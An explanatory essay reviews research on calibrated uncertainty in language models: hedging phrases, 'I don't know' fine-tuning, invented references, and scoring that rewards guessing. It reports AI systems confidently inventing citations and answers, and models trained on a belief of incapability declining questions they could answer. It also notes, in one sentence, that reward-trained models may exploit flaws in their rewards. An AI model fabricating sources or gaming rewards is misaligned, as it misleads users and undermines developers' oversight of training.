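If models connected confident wording with knowledge, a confident phrase should tend to precede a correct answer. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested this by adding 50 phrases to trivia questions and having GPT-3 continue text such as "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's". Its answers were correct 40% of the time on average after phrases of certainty and 47% after phrases of doubt. Verbs that presuppose the truth, such as "realize", caused most of the drop in accuracy. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" cut accuracy to 14%, while accuracy was 100% with many other phrases. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, at about three points on one set of questions.

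The researchers looked for a cause in the Pile, a popular collection of pretraining text. In its pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, at 436 per million words compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those who know the answer often soften it out of politeness. Even "100%" often expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 of 100 sampled uses expressed complete certainty.

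This explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it by training a model on altered text. They also chose the phrases themselves, so the experiment shows how a model continues expressions of certainty that someone else chose, not how it chooses its own. Upweighting carefully worded documents might make such phrases more informative, since "I'm certain" would more often mean that the writer was certain, but it would still reflect the writer's certainty rather than the model's.

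### "I don't know" in the right places

An experiment on fine-tuning comes closer to testing the mismatch between writer and model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, measured how familiar trivia questions were to Llama 2 7B by sampling 12 answers to each and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model:

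| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly invented answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| Just as many "I don't know" answers, but not matched to unfamiliar questions | No different from familiar questions |

Kang and colleagues explain that a model has too little relevant knowledge to learn the answers to unfamiliar questions one by one. It can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get, and it then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. To check this, they labelled half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in training B and the other half C, and the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C.

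The second version shows that a model can learn from examples to admit ignorance selectively if the examples match what it doesn't know. Human writing may not match the gaps in a model's knowledge. The pharmacologist's paper resembles the first training set, because it gives a correct, unhedged answer that the model can't yet produce for itself. Hedges that reflect only the writer's ignorance resemble the third. Kang and colleagues didn't study pretraining, but it also rewards a model for learning the usual form of an answer it can't work out.

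A developer could look for documents that happen to hedge the claims the model often gets wrong. They would have to test the model on the claims in each document and repeat the tests for every new model, because each has different gaps in its knowledge.

### Hedges and errors in finished assistants

Current assistants' hedges carry only a little information about the assistants' errors. Liu and Cohan tested whether a model uses each phrase consistently, even if not as people do. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and by 12 to 29 points when they came from a different one.

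Most models ranked phrases in a fairly similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can get some idea of whether a model like this is unsure from whether it hedges, but they can learn little from its choice between "perhaps" and "probably".

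Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that models add unprompted. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. A reader given a random pair of answers, one right and one wrong, would identify the wrong one 56% of the time by hedging alone, compared with 50% by guessing.

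When a question was incomplete, the models asked for more information or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of these answers were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

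The 75.3% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because Sadi and colleagues didn't count words such as "likely" as hedges. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged caveats. And since these were finished assistants, training on ratings from annotators who like assertive answers could have removed hedges the models had learned earlier.

### Training on a belief of being incapable

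Training text can also change how a model behaves in situations that the text never mentions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this using a theory from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck that underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions as well as what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. If a model trained only on the reactions acquired the belief behind them, its other responses should change too.

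The researchers chose six beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named a belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on each set of reactions separately.

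The researchers tested the models with a clinician-written questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Five parts of the questionnaire covered topics that the training reactions didn't, such as coping and explaining events. In those parts, the models chose the reply that fitted their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the average was 16.7%. Fine-tuning on neutral reactions to the same events didn't reproduce this shift.

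The researchers had predicted that a belief of being incapable would also make a model more likely to say "I don't know". To test this, they added that option to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They compared the "incapable" and "capable" versions of each model on the questions that both had answered correctly without the option:

| Model | Probability of "I don't know", "incapable" version | Probability of "I don't know", "capable" version | Ratio |
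|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (three training runs) | 9.8–12.9% | 3.1–4.4% | 2.7–3.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |

The "incapable" versions were therefore about three to six times as likely as the versions with the opposite belief to say they didn't know something they had answered correctly. These ratios don't show how far either version moved from the original model. Copying probably doesn't explain the difference, because "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 reactions written from the belief of being incapable. It appeared in 5 of the reactions written from the belief of being worthless, and that belief had a smaller effect on this test.

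This is good evidence that models can learn more than wording, since reactions to late buses affected answers to trivia. But the models hadn't learned to judge their own knowledge well, because they became more doubtful about answers they had right. Upweighting heavily hedged documents could have a similar effect if the model learned to be unsure in general rather than only where doubt is warranted.

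The size of the shift also depended on how the researchers presented the reactions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift on the questionnaire was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies in a conversation. The same sentences produced a shift of 16.5 points as the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 points as entries in the model's own thought record and 11.2 points as examples on a therapy worksheet. Two other models showed the same order. Wu and colleagues made this comparison only on the questionnaire, so they don't know whether the effect on "I don't know" answers also weakens.

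A corpus consists of other people's words, so its effect on a model's view of itself may be weaker too. The effect might not disappear, since at least half of the shift remained even with the worksheet. It may also be weaker because a corpus mixes many authors. When the researchers replaced some of the reactions with ones written from a different belief, the trained belief stood out less than when they used neutral replacements. These results come from fine-tuning on a few hundred short replies, and nobody knows whether pretraining on long documents would work the same way.

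### References in the right format

A careful writer reads a paper before citing it, but the training text includes only the citation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, distinguish recurring patterns, such as grammar, from one-off details, where pretraining makes some errors unavoidable. A reference contains both, since its format recurs in millions of documents while a particular paper's title and page numbers may appear only a few times. A model can therefore learn what references look like without learning which papers exist.

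Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, showed that a model trained on scholarly text can still learn the wording without the judgement. Its developers trained it on data that included 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific documents, with special markers around the citations. Few developers would weight academic text that heavily. Users found that it wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense and invented papers, attributing some to real researchers, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

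In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder checked 636 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced for short literature reviews. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented. The invented references named real journals, and 18% of them included a link, compared with 5% of the genuine ones, so a scorer that gave credit for links would have favoured the invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) adds that the invented references often combined real authors' names with fictitious titles.

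Newer models still invent references when they can't search the web. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports invention rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were invented and 31.8% were correct in every detail checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest invention rate, partly because it answered only about half the time. Only one other model ever declined to give a reference.

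Invented references also get into published papers, and from there into future training data. An audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences found invented references in 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes another study of 100 invented or corrupted references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Two-thirds of those references were completely made up.

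Removing such papers from a corpus would be worthwhile, but it probably wouldn't stop models from inventing references. The biomedical study found that models rarely repeated invented references already in circulation and generally produced new ones, as we would expect if they had learned the format and were filling it in. A search tool is a more direct remedy because it lets the assistant open a source before citing it, as the careful writer did.

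### Opposing views out of habit

Models could learn to present opposing views superficially. A writer who supports a 20 mph limit knows the objections because she heard them at the council meeting, but a model may learn only that careful essays tend to have a paragraph near the end that starts with "On the other hand". It could then add such a paragraph where none is needed, or raise an objection nobody has made.

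There is less evidence about this than about references. Sadi and colleagues also asked their five models 100 opinion questions and rated 67.8% of the answers to complete questions as balanced. They didn't compare open questions with settled ones, so the figure can't show whether the models kept balanced answers for the open ones. A better test would ask about both kinds in the same form. A model would be showing judgement rather than habit if it offered an opposing view on 90% of the open questions but only 5% of the settled ones, instead of on 90% of both.

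Imitation may work better for fair treatment of opposing views than for citing evidence. Arguments about abortion or the minimum wage appear in thousands of documents, so a model's training data probably covers opposing views at least as widely as most writers' reading does. The model is more likely to invent objections in small or local disputes, where its training data contains almost nothing.

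### Training against the model's own accuracy

Developers can train a model on its own record of right and wrong answers, which imitating human writing doesn't provide. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans did this in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, either as a percentage or in words. They based the target confidence for each problem on GPT-3's success rate on problems of that type, not on how sure a person would have been. The model's stated confidence remained moderately well calibrated on types of problem it hadn't been trained on.

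Kang and colleagues got a similar result with rewards. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 3 and "I don't know" scored 0. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 60%. A model trained this way increasingly said "I don't know" as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed instead.

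*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reasoning. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt many problems and then training it on the successful attempts. Yeom and colleagues say this makes the model overconfident. Their method also trains the model to judge whether its attempts are right. It improved accuracy and calibration in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, especially those with at least 3 billion parameters. Weighting 10 attempts by the model's confidence in each worked as well as taking a majority vote among 30 attempts from a model trained in the usual way.

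These methods need questions with known answers, such as arithmetic, trivia and code. It is much harder to judge whether a historian's interpretation deserves a "probably". Zhou and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that methods for calibrating numbers don't transfer well to words. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* warns that a model trained on rewards may learn to exploit flaws in them.

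Careful documents could still be useful as preparation for further training. In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write long answers with calibrated wording. They first taught it the wording by fine-tuning it on passages containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Then they taught it when to use that wording, using reinforcement learning to reward passages that would help a reader make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. The resulting model was better calibrated than models trained only to be factual, and about as accurate.

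The order matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. If a model expresses doubt in one answer in a thousand, a batch of 64 answers has a 6% chance of containing an example to reward. If it does so in one answer in twenty, the chance is 96%. Text with epistemic virtues could also teach habits that a word list doesn't capture, such as expressing doubt about a specific claim or saying what evidence would settle it.

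Upweighting careful documents may not be necessary to teach calibration. Ordinary corpora already contain millions of uses of "probably", and Band and colleagues taught calibration through fine-tuning. None of these experiments tested whether calibration training works better on a base model that has seen extra careful text. Later training could also erode whatever the model learned from those documents.

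### Tests that reward guessing

A model that had learned good judgement would score lower on most tests if it admitted ignorance instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations in 2025 and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

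One proposal is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at a threshold of 90%.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 questions out of 100. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. Ordinary marking gives the first model 70 and the second 76. With a 50% threshold, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, the first still scores 70 and the second drops to 52. Developers who choose training documents by their effect on ordinary benchmarks could therefore reject documents that trained a model to respond "I don't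 know" instead of guessing.
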